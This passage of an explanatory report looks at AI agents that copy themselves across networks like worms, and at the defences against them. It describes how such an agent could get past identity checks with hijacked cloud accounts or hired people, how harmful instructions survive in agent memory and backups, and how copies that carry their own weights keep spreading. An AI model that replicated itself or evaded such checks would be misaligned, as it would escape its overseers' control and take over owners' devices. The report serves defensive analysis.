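Defenders also have to clean more than the model. Matsuoka points out that harmful instructions can survive in an agent's memory, add-ons or settings after the model is replaced, and that restoring a backup may bring them back. In an invented example with two kinds of agent, neither kind could sustain an outbreak alone, but because each also infected the other, the outbreak grew by a factor of 1.09 per generation. Isolating the agents and stopping them from saving harmful instructions cut the factor to 0.38, so the outbreak died out.

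*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* proposes that companies use the worm's method defensively, by having an agent search their networks for weaknesses and fix them before an intruder arrives. It also recommends dividing networks so that one infected machine cannot reach all the others. Both measures would work against a worm with no central server. They would protect household devices less, because these seldom have an administrator to run such an agent or install its fixes.

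**Checking who rents computing power** could stop an agent at a step that models can otherwise complete easily. The models that UK AISI tested in 2025 could use cloud companies' websites but failed a simulated identity check, so real checks might have stopped them.

An identity check has to cover many companies to be of much use. The four machines in Palisade's international chain came from three cloud providers, so strict rules at one of them would have left the other two available. An agent could also get around the check by using a hijacked cloud account whose owner had already passed it, or by paying a person to open an account.

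**Removing default passwords** leaves fewer machines to hijack. Britain has banned easily guessed default passwords on household devices, and Bada reports that manufacturers' duties under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act begin in December 2027. These rules don't cover devices already in people's homes, which may stay in use for years.

Banning default passwords would not have stopped Kimwolf either, because the devices it took over required no password. Even a strong password would not have prevented infection by XCPE, a botnet of more than 1.3 million TV boxes that Google and its partners dismantled in the autumn of 2026. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Shutting the Door on the XCPE Botnet*, the manufacturer had deliberately built the malicious software into the boxes and hidden it from Google's tests.

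**Shutting down the operator's own servers** stops machines that depend on those servers for orders, at least until they find a replacement. It would also work against Symantec's "Skynet" agent if the harness ran on only one machine. It works least well against copies that carry both a model and a harness and can choose their own targets. Seizing a server might still give investigators records of where the copies are.

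### What governments can do in an emergency

Police and prosecutors already use several of these remedies together. *Justice Department strips malware blamed for US cyberattacks* (Phillips, 2026) reports that US authorities removed the malware Gootloader from more than 100 servers in November and seized web domains that criminals had used to spread it. Removing an AI copy from a server would be similar once investigators had found it. But cleaning two million TV boxes in homes around the world is a much bigger job than cleaning a hundred servers.

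Acting across borders also takes time. The US operation against another malware network, Sality, involved investigators in Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania, along with Europol and the EU's judicial agency, according to the US Justice Department (2026). The Kimwolf seizure came eleven weeks after Synthient published its findings. Palisade's agent crossed three borders in under three hours, though the researchers had prepared every machine it attacked.

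A worm that spread slowly would give governments more time. Kimwolf could recover in days because its malware was small and installed quickly, whereas an AI worm on television boxes would need weeks to infect as many devices. An operator could shorten that time by taking over the boxes with ordinary malware first and installing the model afterwards.

If selective measures failed, a government could order internet providers to disconnect whole networks. That would stop copies from spreading into or out of those networks and cut off any that relied on a hosted model. But copies with their own weights could keep running and start spreading again when the connection returned. Hospitals and businesses would also lose the network, and defenders could not easily send out updates. Disconnecting only the machines with powerful graphics processors would do less damage and might achieve more against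 something like the Toronto-led worm, whose weaker copies depend on those machines.

### Developers' rules on replication

AI companies could act earlier, by withholding or securing a model that can replicate before anyone outside has access to it. Anthropic and OpenAI both once treated this ability as a reason to do so. Air and colleagues trace how that changed:

- Anthropic's safety policy at first required a stricter set of safeguards, called ASL-3, for a model capable of autonomous replication. The 2024 version made the ability a "checkpoint" that did not by itself require those safeguards. The 2026 version removed it from the ASL-3 thresholds altogether.
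- The second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework moved replication from its tracked categories, which can hold up a release, to its research categories, which cannot.

OpenAI uses the research categories for abilities that might cause severe harm but do not yet meet its criteria for tracking. Anthropic intended its checkpoint to prompt further testing before the company decided whether a model needed stronger safeguards.

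There is a reasonable case for both changes. Copying is not harmful in itself, and companies can guard a closed model's weights against theft whether or not their policies mention replication. Holding back a closed model would do nothing about open models, such as Qwen3.6-27B, that can already copy themselves.

Critics reply that the companies relaxed their rules just as the danger became real. The blog Live in the Future argues that "the guardrails came down in near-perfect lockstep with the capabilities going up". In Palisade's tests, the success rate of Anthropic's models rose from 6 to 81 percent, an increase that Casanova-Mazet, an expert quoted by Live Science, considers the new part of the study.

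But Anthropic first weakened its rule in 2024, before it released any of the models in that comparison. The 81 percent figure is also weak evidence that Anthropic's own weights could get out, because Opus 4.6 was copying Qwen's weights.

The critics have a stronger case when they ask what replaced the old rules. Air and colleagues note that both companies still describe self-replication as a key ability in scenarios where people lose control of AI. If a company removes a threshold because better measurements or safeguards have made it unnecessary, it can name those measurements or safeguards and say what result would make it act. Otherwise a rise from 6 to 81 percent has no set consequence, and somebody has to decide what to do while a release is waiting.

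Anthropic issued its October warning in the same year that it dropped its threshold, which sharpens the contrast. But the warning was mainly about small models that anyone can download. Anthropic's policy, like any developer's, covers only its own models and cannot keep another company from publishing weights.

### "Here to stay" or ordinary security

NDTV's *Could AI Infect Your Smart TV?* reports that, in that warning, Anthropic's researchers advised people to make their systems harder to attack but also to prepare for a world in which AI replicators are "here to stay". They recommended that providers quarantine infected homes, citing the Mirai study, and that manufacturers ship devices with safer settings. They see slow replicators as an early sign of faster ones that could break into better-protected machines or steal access to hosted models.

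Michael Bailey, the botnet researcher at Georgia Tech, told Engadget that the right response looks much like what security specialists have long done, which is to patch devices, isolate them and use good passwords. Bailey said that even a misbehaving agent will "have a hard time" against hardened devices. The Korea Times reports that Anthropic's chief executive had already drawn scepticism from security specialists when he raised the idea of a persistent AI botnet in September.

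The two sides recommend nearly the same measures and disagree mainly about how much they will achieve. Bailey is probably right about machines that somebody looks after. None of the AI worms tested so far has faced an active defender, and several got in through weaknesses that routine maintenance would have removed.

The history of botnets supports Anthropic's view of machines that nobody looks after. In 2019, three years after Mirai's best-known attacks, Kaspersky still found it on 21 percent of infected household devices. BADBOX is on its third version. The methods that worked against these botnets were well known, but manufacturers kept selling insecure devices and few owners had any reason to suspect theirs.

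An AI worm could last for years in the same way without becoming very capable, since even two million TV boxes have little computing power for running a model. It would be a more serious threat if it reached data-centre processors, which Anthropic considers possible but did not test. But the owners of those machines can usually patch them, watch their traffic and switch them off. Synthient's *A Broken System Fueling Botnets* advises owners of infected TV boxes to wipe or destroy them, and destroying a box would work just as well if it were running part of an AI model.
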